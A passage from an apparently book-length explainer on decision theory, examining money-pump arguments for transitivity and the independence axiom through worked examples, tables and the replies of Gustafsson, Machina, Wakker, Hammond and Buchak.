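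People can also acquire cyclic preferences by deferring to others. Suppose three colleagues rank the contracts ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Anyone who always sides with the majority therefore has Mr S.'s preferences.

### Why bother with the trades?

Davidson and colleagues thought the bribes only made an existing fault obvious. They held that when an agent chooses rationally, there is no other option he prefers to the one he picks, but whichever contract Mr S. picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that this makes the trades unnecessary, since the head of department could offer all three contracts at once.

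Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, replies that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. If preferences are only what choices reveal, the contract Mr S. picks is his favourite, and a cycle can appear only over several choices. Piper attributes this view of preference to Davidson and colleagues, but they thought it generally more plausible that preferences are lasting dispositions and choices are evidence of them. On that view, Mr S. can have cyclic preferences before he chooses anything.

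A better reason to keep the trades is that the single-choice argument assumes we should never pick an option when we prefer another, and someone with a cycle can reject that rule. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an alternative, the uncovered-choice rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. Mr S. prefers C to A, but he doesn't prefer C to B, which A beats, so the rule allows him to choose A. It allows B and C for the same reason. But in a money pump, each choice is effectively between two options, and he has a clear preference between any two.

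### How foresight defeats the standard pump

A pump needs only one payment, so later versions omit the others. Let A⁻ be contract A minus $20. Mr S. still prefers A⁻ to B, because $20 is a small price for the higher rank, and he prefers C to A⁻.

Mr S. starts with A. The dean will offer him C for A, then B for C, and then A⁻ for B, stopping if he refuses any offer. If Mr S. treats each offer as if it were the last, he accepts all three and has paid $20 for the contract he started with.

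But the pump is supposed to work on someone who knows all the offers in advance, and such a person can use backward induction:

- If he held B, he would accept A⁻.
- If he held C, accepting B would therefore lead to A⁻. He prefers C, so he would refuse.
- Since he would keep C, the opening offer is really a choice between C and A. He accepts C.

Mr S. ends up with C and has paid nothing. He prefers C to the contract he started with, so nobody has exploited him.

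Planning ahead is enough only if he also predicts his own behaviour. He might plan to accept the first two offers and stop at B, which the uncovered-choice rule allows. But once he has B, he prefers A⁻ and takes it.

### Repeating the offers

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against agents who use backward induction. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a version with a single payment. The dean makes the same offers as before, but if Mr S. refuses one, the dean repeats it at the next stage. There are always three stages.

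The table works backwards from the last stage. "Leads to" means what Mr S. finally holds, given what he would do later.

| Stage | He holds | Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | A⁻ | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| 3 | C | B | B | C | Accept |
| 3 | A | C | C | A | Accept |
| 2 | C | B | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| 2 | A | C | B | C | Accept |
| 1 | A | C | A⁻ | B | Accept |

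In the standard pump, Mr S. could stop at C by refusing B. In this pump, if he refuses an offer, he only gets it again, and he would accept it at the last stage. He therefore accepts all three offers and ends up with A⁻, despite foreseeing everything.

The weakness of this reasoning is that Mr S. must assume he would choose perfectly even after making a mistake. According to the table, refusing the opening offer would be a mistake, but he needs that assumption to work this out. The game theorist Ken Binmore criticised backward induction for this in 1987. Someone who has just acted irrationally may do so again, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational actions could become a bad habit.

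*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of how this can block the pump. Suppose Mr S. expects that if he accepted C at the first stage, he would foolishly refuse B twice and be left with C. He also expects that if he refused C at first, he would choose well afterwards and end up with B. He prefers B to C, so he should refuse C, and he predicts foolish choices only if he first makes the mistake of accepting it. His expectations are consistent, and he pays nothing.

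Tom Dougherty proposed a pump in 2014 that avoids backward induction. The agent has cyclic preferences over three goods and owns one unit of each. It can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small payment, a unit of B for one of A. Each swap looks attractive whether or not the agent makes the others, and making all three leaves it with its original goods minus the payment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that the goods must come in interchangeable units, which rules out goods such as professorships, and that the agent's preference for an extra unit must not depend on how many it already has. Accepting one swap must also not affect how the agent handles the next, so a form of the worry about later irrationality remains.

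### Asking for the payment first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler solution, which they call the upfront money pump. Mr S. again starts with A, but the dean now begins by asking for the money:

1. Pay $20 and keep A, with no further offers. This gives him A⁻.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C.

Accepting any offer ends the process, and refusing all three leaves him with A for free.

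At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. When the dean offers B, refusing therefore means getting C, and he prefers B, so he would take it. When the dean asks for $20, refusing therefore means getting B, and he prefers A⁻, so he pays, in effect to avoid an exchange that he knows he would otherwise make.

This pump requires a weaker assumption about Mr S.'s later rationality because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the process. We need only assume that he stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points he can reach without making a mistake.

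Suppose he could rationally refuse both to pay and to take B. He would reach the offer of C without having made a mistake, so he would still be rational and would take C. But he could foresee this when the dean offered B, and he prefers B to C, so refusing B would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Now suppose only that he could rationally refuse to pay. He would still be rational when the dean offered B, so he would accept it, since we have just seen that refusing B would be a mistake. But he could foresee this, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay would be irrational, contrary to what we supposed.

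Mr S. could not avoid a mistake if paying were irrational too, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that nothing in the assumptions implies that it is. If he expects to take B after refusing, paying is the sensible choice.

The same defence fails for repeated offers. If we suppose that Mr S. can rationally refuse the opening offer, then refusing would leave him with B. To contradict this supposition, we would have to show that accepting leads to A⁻, which he prefers to B. But accepting might be irrational, and we can't use the weaker assumption to predict what he would do after an irrational choice.

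The upfront pump also works on longer cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and so on down to Xₙ, but prefers Xₙ to X₁. The agent starts with X₁. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to go away and, if the agent refuses, offers X₂, then X₃ and so on up to Xₙ. The agent would accept Xₙ at the end, so it would accept Xₙ₋₁ just before that, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the payment.

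The loss can also be large. Suppose Mr S.'s preferences remain cyclic whenever each contract costs one cent more than the next one in the cycle. The dean can end with an offer of C for one cent, precede it with B for two cents and A for three, and carry on until the opening demand is $1,000,000.02. Reasoning by backward induction, Mr S. should pay it. This takes about a hundred million offers, and his preferences must stay the same however much money is at stake, which is hard to believe of a man whose cycle depends on a $1,000 difference in salary. The basic argument, however, needs only one small payment.

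### Could he really have kept the contract?

Some philosophers object that Mr S. does not make a mistake by paying. When the dean asks for $20, he cannot make his later self refuse B and C, so he can't be sure of keeping A for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* agrees that paying is reasonable, given his preferences. It criticizes the preferences themselves, since they are the reason he can't rely on himself to refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz were more cautious in 2020, leaving open whether being vulnerable to exploitation shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

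In 2017 Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, self-regulation, which roughly tells an agent to avoid, if it can, any option that could lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full menu. The uncovered-choice rule excludes A⁻ when A is also available, because A beats both A⁻ and everything that A⁻ beats. So Mr S. should refuse to pay, and he can then take B. Gustafsson replies that this refusal is still irrational by the two-step argument. Ahmed answers that a self-regulating agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters a great deal for predicting what agents with such preferences will do.

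Gustafsson therefore gives another pump, which works roughly like this. Mr S. has a ticket that is equally likely to give him each of the three contracts. The dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If Mr S. refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, the contract that Mr S. prefers to the one he has drawn. Mr S. will accept whichever contract he draws, provided that his preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $40. His chances of ending up with each contract are therefore equal either way, but he loses $40 if he refuses the first offer and $20 if he accepts it. If he could choose among all the outcomes at once, he would prefer the ticket with nothing to pay over either of these. But he can't avoid both, so self-regulation does not stop him from paying the $20.

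### From cycles to transitivity

The theorem requires transitivity, which rules out more than cycles of strict preference. The tea drinker who prefers 10 grams of sugar to 12, but cannot taste a difference of one gram, violates transitivity without having such a cycle. The upfront pump does not work on this person. Suppose they have the 10-gram cup, and the seller asks for a payment to go away. If they refuse, the seller will offer the 12-gram cup and then the 11-gram cup. They can turn down the 12-gram cup and, whatever they do about the 11-gram cup, end up with a cup at least as good as the one they started with. They therefore have no reason to pay.

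One repair is to turn the indifferences into preferences by souring the options. Suppose the tea drinker would still rather pay 2p for the 10-gram cup than have the 12-gram cup for free. We then have:

- The 10-gram cup at 2p is better than the free 12-gram cup.
- The free 12-gram cup is better than the 11-gram cup at 1p, because they taste the same and one is cheaper.
- The 11-gram cup at 1p is better than the 10-gram cup at 2p, for the same reason.

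This is a cycle of strict preference, so the upfront pump applies. The same method works for someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A.

The argument relies on a questionable assumption that if two options are equally good, souring one makes it worse than the other. This is a special case of transitivity, so, as *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges, the argument partly assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap and is open to the same kind of pump. This part of the defence therefore depends on the argument for completeness.

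His other repair uses gambles. Suppose a spinner can stop on red, blue or green, and the colour determines how much sugar is in the cup.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10 g | 12 g | 11 g |
| Second gamble | 12 g | 11 g | 10 g |
| Third gamble | 11 g | 10 g | 12 g |

The first gamble gives the tea drinker a better cup than the second on red and an equally good one on blue and green. The second is better than the third on green and equally good otherwise, and the third is better than the first on blue and equally good otherwise. According to event-wise dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. So the tea drinker should prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which gives us another cycle to use in a money pump.

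The argument relies heavily on the dominance principle. If the three colours are equally likely, each gamble gives the same chances of the same cups, so all three are the same lottery in the theorem's sense. Someone who accepts that only the final chances matter then faces a contradiction before any trading starts. If the chances are unequal, the gambles are different lotteries and the argument needs the money pump. Gustafsson concedes that the dominance principle may partly assume the next axiom, independence, though he answers the usual counterexamples separately.

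*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) raises two problems for an earlier version of this argument (Gustafsson 2010). Mongin accepts the dominance principle but doubts that it always applies. The tea drinker might be certain that the spinner will never stop on red, whatever the seller says. The first gamble then has no advantage over the second, and the cycle breaks. This objection has little force in the VNM setting, where the agent knows the probabilities.

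The other problem is that preferences may depend on the event. Mongin imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year, without knowing how fit they will be. They will find all three climbs equally dull if they are in excellent condition and equally dreadful if they are in poor condition. They will have preferences like the tea drinker's only if they are fairly fit, so a gamble that depends on their fitness involves too few strict preferences to produce a cycle. Using a spinner does not remove the problem, because the climber is still uncertain about their fitness whichever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

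For this climber, one answer is to wait until they know they will be fairly fit. The spinner then produces the cycle as before, and a money-pump argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent would pay. This answer does not cover someone who has intransitive preferences only because they are averaging over several possible conditions.

### What the arguments assume

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists the premises of each argument, and the table compares them.

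| Premise | Against cycles | Transitivity by souring | Transitivity by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses backward induction at points it can reach without a mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If X is better than Y, some soured X is still better than Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-tree separability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
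| The series of offers is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferences that would force irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Souring one of two equally good options makes it the worse one | No | Yes | No |
| Event-wise dominance | No | No | Yes |

Completeness is on the list because transitivity also fails when someone finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, but cannot rank X against Z. None of the pumps so far covers this case. Without completeness, the souring and dominance arguments still support a weaker condition that Gustafsson calls strong acyclicity, which rules out any loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Mr S. and the tea drinker both violate this condition, but someone who cannot rank X against Z may not.

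### Resolute choice

All of these arguments assume decision-tree separability. In the upfront pump, this assumption matters most when the dean offers C. Mr S. then compares C only with A, regardless of any plan he made at the start. Under separability, he can remember the past and consider the future, but he can't treat a past plan or a lost opportunity as a reason in itself.

A common objection is that Mr S. knows all the offers, so he could decide at the outset to refuse them and then do so. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea as resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent sticks to its plan even where it would choose differently without the plan, so a resolute Mr S. keeps A and loses nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

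Mr S. can most directly stick to his plan by refusing C when the dean offers it, even though he still prefers C to A. Gustafsson objects that Mr S.'s preferences already include everything he cares about, so by refusing, he chooses what he thinks is worse, all things considered.

A defender can answer that the policy serves Mr S. well because it leaves him with A, whereas without the plan he would have ended up with A⁻. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to make the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. By the time the dean offers C, Mr S. is choosing between A and C, not between A and A⁻, and he prefers C to A.

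This reply will persuade only people who already think that a choice should depend on what is still available, which is the premise in dispute. The critic also cannot point to a loss, because the resolute Mr S. loses nothing. So the pump shows only that people with cyclic preferences can lose money if they always choose by their present preferences and know that they will keep doing so.

Thoma raised a related objection in 2020. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to do best among the options still open. Criticising a whole series of choices makes sense if the agent aims to do well relative to the options that were open at the start. Thoma argued that neither standard supports both steps of a money-pump argument. Gustafsson responds that we can accept both standards because they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, and that if they conflict for someone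 else, that person's preferences are at fault. He also notes that his own argument relies on a weaker principle than the one Thoma criticises. But someone who accepts only one of the standards has no reason to see the conflict as a fault.

**Changing the preferences.** Mr S. could instead come to prefer A to the other contracts when he makes his plan, so that he doesn't want to accept B or C. Gustafsson regards this as a success for the argument, since Mr S. escapes the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences. He says the same about experiments in which people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely, if they stop by revising their preferences.

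Piper similarly reads McClennen's account of resolute choice as an attempt to show how a rational agent gets rid of cycles, not as a defense of them. The philosopher Frederic Schick had suggested that Mr S. could look back, notice the pattern in his choices and stop. Piper argues that this already requires the ability to make a resolution and keep it, and that an agent who can't remember the past and plan accordingly is not capable of rational choice. If Piper is right, resolute choice and the money-pump argument both lead to the conclusion that a rational agent must get rid of the cycle.

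**Removing the temptation.** In another form, making the plan leaves Mr S. unable to accept B or C. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of ordinary planning, because people can usually change their minds after making a plan. If Mr S. can bind himself to the plan, doing so is a further option at the start and belongs in the decision tree. The dean could construct a case in which this option costs Mr S. more than $20. Gustafsson makes the same point about changing one's preferences. The reply is enough for his argument, which needs only one possible case, but it gives little reason to expect losses where agents can bind themselves cheaply.

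Mr S. might value keeping his resolutions. At his last choice, he may then prefer A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken. Some versions of this argument describe this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of his preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that if it affects what Mr S. wants overall, it belongs among his ordinary preferences.

Gustafsson's main objection is that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. Even when Mr S. made the plan, he preferred that he would take C if he ever had to choose between C and A. He might instead strongly want not to be money-pumped. But when he holds B in the standard pump and the dean offers A⁻, he has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and letting that lost chance influence him would be honouring a sunk cost. Robert Nozick disputes that we should always ignore sunk costs, and Mark Machina has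 argued that risks already borne can matter to a later choice, though Machina's argument is mainly an objection to independence.

Gustafsson acknowledges that he is now restricting what people may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory does not do. The restriction is open to doubt, since many people seem to value keeping their resolutions. But if Mr S. is one of them, his preferences may contain no cycle once the outcomes are fully described, in which case he is not a counterexample to the argument.

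The last form is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to leave it. This never requires anyone to choose against a preference, so it avoids the objection to the first form. It does not help Mr S., who strictly prefers C to A and would therefore abandon his plan when the dean offers C, but it can help an agent who has only a preferential gap between later options.

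## Independence and continuity: two money pumps of unequal strength

*Money-Pump Arguments* introduces independence with the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they may get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. These preferences contain no cycle, so the pump that works on Mr S. does not work on this person.

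Let A be a certain $1M, B an even chance of $3M, and C nothing, and let p be ⅔. Then ApC is a two-in-three chance of $1M, and BpC is a one-in-three chance of $3M, because ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. The person prefers A to B, but BpC to ApC. Even the weak version of independence rules this out, because replacing B with A, which the person prefers, has made the mixture worse.

No utility function can fit both preferences. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). The second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), or u($1M) < ½u($3M).

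### Paying to avoid a welcome offer

The person holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance of $3M, which depends on a die and a coin. If the die shows 1 to 4, the person tosses the coin and wins $3M on heads. If it shows 5 or 6, the ticket is worthless. A trader announces two offers in advance:

1. Before the roll, the person can pay $1,000 to keep the ticket and receive no further offers.
2. If they refuse, and the die shows 1 to 4, they can exchange the ticket for $1M before tossing the coin.

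The second offer is a choice between $1M for certain and an even chance of $3M, so the person would take the $1M. If they refuse to pay before the roll, they therefore have a two-in-three chance of $1M. They prefer the one-in-three chance of $3M, and we can suppose they still prefer it after paying $1,000, so they pay.

| Result | Pays $1,000 | Refuses both offers | Refuses to pay, then takes $1M |
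|---|---|---|---|
| Die shows 1–4, coin lands heads | $3M less $1,000 | $3M | $1M |
| Die shows 1–4, coin lands tails | Loses $1,000 | $0 | $1M |
| Die shows 5 or 6 | Loses $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Each row has a probability of one third, and in each row refusing both offers leaves the person $1,000 better off than paying. The person knew everything about the offers beforehand and still paid for a ticket they could have kept for free. They paid because they could predict that they would later accept an exchange they did not want when they paid.

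The general premises are the same as for the upfront pump against cycles. Paying ends the series of offers, so we only need to assume that the person stays rational at points they can reach without making a mistake.

The fee is needed to show a loss. Without the first offer, the person would end up with a two-in-three chance of $1M. Before the roll, they prefer the original ticket to this prospect, but the prospect is not a souring of the ticket, because it pays more if the coin lands tails. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, still bases an argument on this shorter tree. Its main premise is that a rational agent never follows a plan if they prefer another available plan. Before the roll, the person prefers the plan of keeping the ticket. After a roll of 1 to 4, they prefer to take the $1M. Whichever plan they would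 follow, they violate the premise at one of these two points. This version needs neither a trader nor a payment, but it is easier to reject its premise than to defend paying for nothing.

### The Allais preferences

Maurice Allais's 1953 example involves four gambles with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Later writers usually change these to $1M and $5M.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
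| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gambles 1 and 2 give the same prize in the last column, and so do gambles 3 and 4. In the other two columns, gamble 1 matches gamble 3, and gamble 2 matches gamble 4. With u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M), and the second requires the reverse inequality.

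The die-and-coin pump may not work on people with the Allais preferences. Removing the last column leaves a choice between $1M for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5M, and the Allais preferences do not determine how someone would choose. A preference either way conflicts with one of the two Allais preferences, and we could then use the simple pump, but someone might be indifferent.

*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore uses both preferences in one pump, adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The person starts with a ticket that gives gamble 3 if a coin lands heads and gamble 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to replace gamble 3 with gamble 4, or gamble 2 with gamble 1, for $200. The person will accept either exchange if their preferences are strong enough to outweigh the $200.

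Before the toss, the original ticket gives a 5 per cent chance of $5M, a 50 per cent chance of $1M and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. An even chance of gamble 4 or gamble 1 gives the same chances. Each exchange is attractive on its own, but planning to accept whichever one comes up costs the person $200 without improving their chances. So if the trader offers before the toss to go away for $100, the person pays, although they could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing every offer.

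This pump also needs the premise that a rational agent prefers gamble B to gamble A if we can pair every result of A with an equally probable result of B, and A's result is always a soured version of B's. People who dislike risk can accept this, because A is no safer than B. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger principle.

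The book uses the same pump against people who prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, as in an example by Daniel Ellsberg. That dispute lies outside the VNM theorem, which takes all probabilities as given.

### From the weak version to the one the theorem needs

Both pumps exploit reversals of strict preference, but the theorem assumes more than the absence of such reversals. The person who stops caring about the chance of coffee once it reaches 50 per cent violates the strong version of independence without reversing a preference in either way.

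To reach such cases, Gustafsson converts indifference into a reversal. Suppose someone prefers $1M to an even chance of $3M, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1M and a one-in-three chance of $3M. Suppose also that $999,000 for certain is still better than the even chance of $3M. Then:

- A two-in-three chance of $999,000 is worse than a two-in-three chance of $1M, because the prize is smaller and the chance is the same.
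- By transitivity, a two-in-three chance of $999,000 is therefore worse than a one-in-three chance of $3M.

The person now prefers $999,000 to the even chance of $3M, but has the opposite preference when the chance of winning falls by a third. We can run the original pump with $999,000 in place of $1M.

The first step uses a form of stochastic dominance, the principle that improving a possible result without changing its probability makes a lottery better. Few people would deny this about money, but the climber who stops caring about £5 whenever there is a risk of a fatal fall rejects it. The argument can't prove the climber wrong, because it assumes the principle that the climber rejects.

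The agent could also have a preferential gap between the two mixtures instead of being indifferent, so the argument needs completeness as well. This table lists what each argument needs beyond the premises of the money pump against cyclic preferences.

| Target | Additional premises |
|---|---|
| The weak version of independence | None |
| The ban on Allais preferences | Souring every result of a gamble, with the same probabilities, makes it worse |
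| The strong version | Completeness, transitivity and stochastic dominance |
| The biconditional version | The same three, and the premise that souring an option always makes it worse |

Money-pump arguments can establish only the weak version of independence without assuming completeness, transitivity or any dominance principle. The argument for the version that the theorem needs assumes completeness. In 2020 Gustafsson wrote that money-pump arguments seemed unable to establish completeness, though his book later offered a money pump for it. If that pump fails, so does this argument for independence.

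### Making book against oneself

The idea that violating independence costs money dates back at least to the "book-making" argument that Savage put to Samuelson in 1950. Green (1987) reports in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* that the argument was widely quoted but apparently unpublished. Green works out what it can prove for agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and respect stochastic dominance.

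Green's trader knows the agent's preferences, can arrange for a risk to unfold in stages, and can offer exchanges between the stages. Suppose our gambler starts with the two-in-three chance of $1M. They will pay to exchange it for the one-in-three chance of $3M. If the die then shows 1 to 4, they will pay again to exchange the coin toss for a certain $1M, which is what their original ticket would have given them without either payment.

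Green's argument resembles the standard pump against Mr S, because Green's agents judge each exchange as if no other would follow. A gambler with foresight would not pay for the first exchange, because he would see that the second cancels it. Gustafsson avoids this problem by starting with the other ticket and asking for the payment first.

Green also found that the result depends on the agent's initial wealth. An agent who violates independence can lose money in this way from at least some risky starting position, if the trader can see how the risk turns out. If the trader can't, the agent may still end up with worse chances overall, but the trader is no longer guaranteed a profit.

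If an agent starts with a sure sum of money, avoiding such losses requires only quasi-convexity, which means that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both of them. Suppose an agent values a mixture at $100 but each of its two component lotteries at only $90. The trader sells the agent the mixture for $100, waits to see which component the agent gets, and buys it back for $90. An agent with quasi-convex preferences can't lose a sure sum in this way, even if they violate independence. Green therefore describes the paper as giving "only a qualified bolstering" to the case for expected utility.

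These limits matter more for predicting losses than for judging whether the preferences are rational. Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation, but in practice a person may never hold a suitable ticket, and a trader may be unable to tie an offer to the ticket's result.

### Refusing free information

Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) replaces the trader with someone who offers free information. The gambler must choose between the two-in-three chance of $1M and the one-in-three chance of $3M, and can first find out whether the die shows 1 to 4. If they learn that it does, they will choose the $1M, so asking gives them a two-in-three chance of $1M. If they don't ask, they can choose the one-in-three chance of $3M, which they prefer. They therefore turn the information down.

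An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information. Wakker shows that anyone who has complete and transitive preferences but violates independence will refuse it in some situation.

People refuse information for many sensible reasons, such as fear of bad news or the effort of dealing with it. Wakker excludes these by assuming that the information changes nothing except the probabilities. The gambler must keep the same tastes and not care whether the information makes the decision simpler.

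Another objection is that the argument tacitly assumes dynamic consistency, the condition that people agree beforehand with the choices they will make later. Wakker admits that this condition is so close to independence that assuming it would leave the argument with no force, but replies that the gambler only has to predict the later choice and can disapprove of it. The gambler refuses the information because they disapprove of that choice.

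Wakker concedes that the argument may still seem circular, because a defender of independence can always explain away an apparent violation by saying that the information must have changed something else. He suggests that readers could take the paper more as a proposal about how to describe decision problems than as a proof that independence is rational.

### Choosing before or after the roll

Hammond's *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1991) restates a 1988 result that does not depend on the agent suffering a loss. The result concerns rules that recommend a choice at every point in every finite decision tree. Such a rule must satisfy two conditions. The first is consistency, meaning that from any point in a tree onward, the rule recommends what it would if the tree had started at that point. The second is consequentialism, which for Hammond means that if two trees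 make the same final lotteries available, the rule must select the same lotteries in both.

The gambler's problem has two versions. In the first, the gambler chooses between the tickets before the roll. In the second, the die is rolled first, and if it shows 1 to 4, the gambler chooses between $1M and the coin, an even chance of $3M. Both versions offer the same two final lotteries, so consequentialism requires the gambler to choose the same one in each. Consistency requires the choice after the roll to match an ordinary choice between $1M and the coin. Together, the conditions require the gambler to choose $1M over the coin exactly when they would choose the two-in-three chance of $1M over the one-in-three chance of $3M, which is what independence requires.

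Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking from the same conditions. According to Levi, Hammond hoped to settle much of the controversy over ordering and independence by working out what follows from the "almost unquestioned" view that acts get their value from their consequences.

But Hammond's consequentialism is stronger than that view. Our gambler may care only about money and still choose differently before and after the roll. Hammond acknowledges that his condition also requires the structure of the tree not to matter unless it affects the available consequences. He also admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we count everything that could matter as a consequence, such as having kept a resolution or having faced a particular risk. He would rather argue about which consequences to count, and the independence condition then applies to whichever ones we settle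 on.

### Do risks that never materialised still matter?

Arguments of this kind all rely on decision-tree separability or something similar. Once the die has shown a 4, the gambler is supposed to compare $1M with the coin as if 5 and 6 had never been possible. In an influential 1989 reply, the economist Mark Machina objected that this takes independence for granted. If someone's preferences depend on a lottery as a whole, the parts that did not happen may still affect how they value the rest.

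On this view, the gambler chose the $3M ticket as a whole, including the risk that the die would make it worthless. They have borne that risk and can keep to the original ranking by tossing the coin. They then have no reason to pay the trader $1,000 or to refuse Wakker's information. In Hammond's terms, they violate consistency but satisfy consequentialism.

Machina's main illustration is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

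The mother is surely being reasonable. But she cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. If we describe the outcomes this way, her preferences need not violate independence. It's harder to say the same about the gambler. They preferred the $3M ticket because, although they would probably get nothing with it, they might well get nothing with the other ticket too. After a roll of 4, they can have $1M for certain, so that reason no longer applies. If they still have a reason to toss the coin, it must be that they were choosing the whole lottery, and *Money-Pump Arguments* denies that lost possibilities can matter in this way.

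Machina's view also needs a limit on which past risks count. People have survived many risks they no longer remember, and it would be strange if a forgotten escape in childhood affected which ticket they should choose now. A defender could say that only risks within the current decision problem count, but would then need a principled way to decide where that problem began.

None of this proves that rationality requires separability. Allais held that the shape of the whole lottery may matter before a chance event but not afterwards. Both he and Machina can defend the gambler's original preferences, but a gambler who follows Allais and compares only the remaining options is open to the pump, whereas one who follows Machina is not.

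### Giving up ordering instead

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked in 1988 whether someone who finds expected utility too demanding should give up independence or ordering (a complete and transitive ranking). He argued that giving up independence alone leads to incoherence over time.

If the gambler is indifferent between an even chance of $3M and $900,000 for certain, they won't mind which they have after a roll of 1 to 4. But before the roll, they prefer the $3M ticket to a two-in-three chance of $900,000, because they prefer it even to a two-in-three chance of $1M. So replacing a later option with one they will consider exactly as good can change how they judge the earlier choice.

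Seidenfeld argued that agents who keep independence and give up ordering can avoid this incoherence. Their preferences might come from a set of utility functions, so that they prefer one lottery to another only if it has higher expected utility under every function. Such agents may have many preferential gaps, but they never have both of the gambler's preferences, because no utility function fits both.

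Hammond's conditions also rule out this alternative, but largely because of how he defines preference. Seidenfeld's suggestion avoids the money pumps in this section, but it leaves open whether an agent can be exploited through gaps in its preferences.

### Weighting for risk

Buchak (2013), in *Risk and Rationality*, defends agents who violate independence because they care about how risk is spread across the possible outcomes. Her theory uses the rank-dependent formula, in which a function of the probabilities weights each step up from the worst outcome. She interprets this function as the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes without misjudging their probability.

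For example, let the function be P², and let $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 in Allais's example then scores 1. Gamble 2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers gamble 1. Gamble 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and gamble 4 scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so the agent prefers gamble 4 and therefore has both Allais preferences.

This agent prefers a 10/11 chance of $5M, which scores 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, to $1M, which scores 1, so the simple pump works. Suppose the agent has $1M, and a trader will draw a ball from a hundred numbered 1 to 100. If the number is 11 or lower, the trader will offer to exchange the $1M for a 10/11 chance of $5M, and the agent will accept. Before the draw, this prospect is the same as gamble 2, so it scores 0.9901, while keeping the $1M scores 1. A fee that takes the same amount of utility from every outcome lowers the score by that amount,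 so the agent will pay any such fee below 0.0099 to stop the trader from making the offer, even though it could keep the full $1M by declining the offer.

A defender of Buchak's theory can follow Machina and let the agent stick to the original ranking, which avoids the fee. Alternatively, the defender can accept that the agent will pay and deny that this is irrational. From the agent's present point of view, the fee buys protection against the agent's own later choice. Buchak similarly argues that cautious agents can rationally turn down free evidence, because it may lead them to a choice that is worse from their present point of view.

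*Money-Pump Arguments* would answer that the agent needs protection only because of their preferences. Unlike the collector whose taste in pictures changes overnight, they have the same preferences throughout. This is a serious drawback of combining Buchak's theory with separability. Whether it shows irrationality depends on whether a rational agent must be able to rely on themselves, and someone who values caution for its own sake may not accept that requirement.

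### A second candy bar

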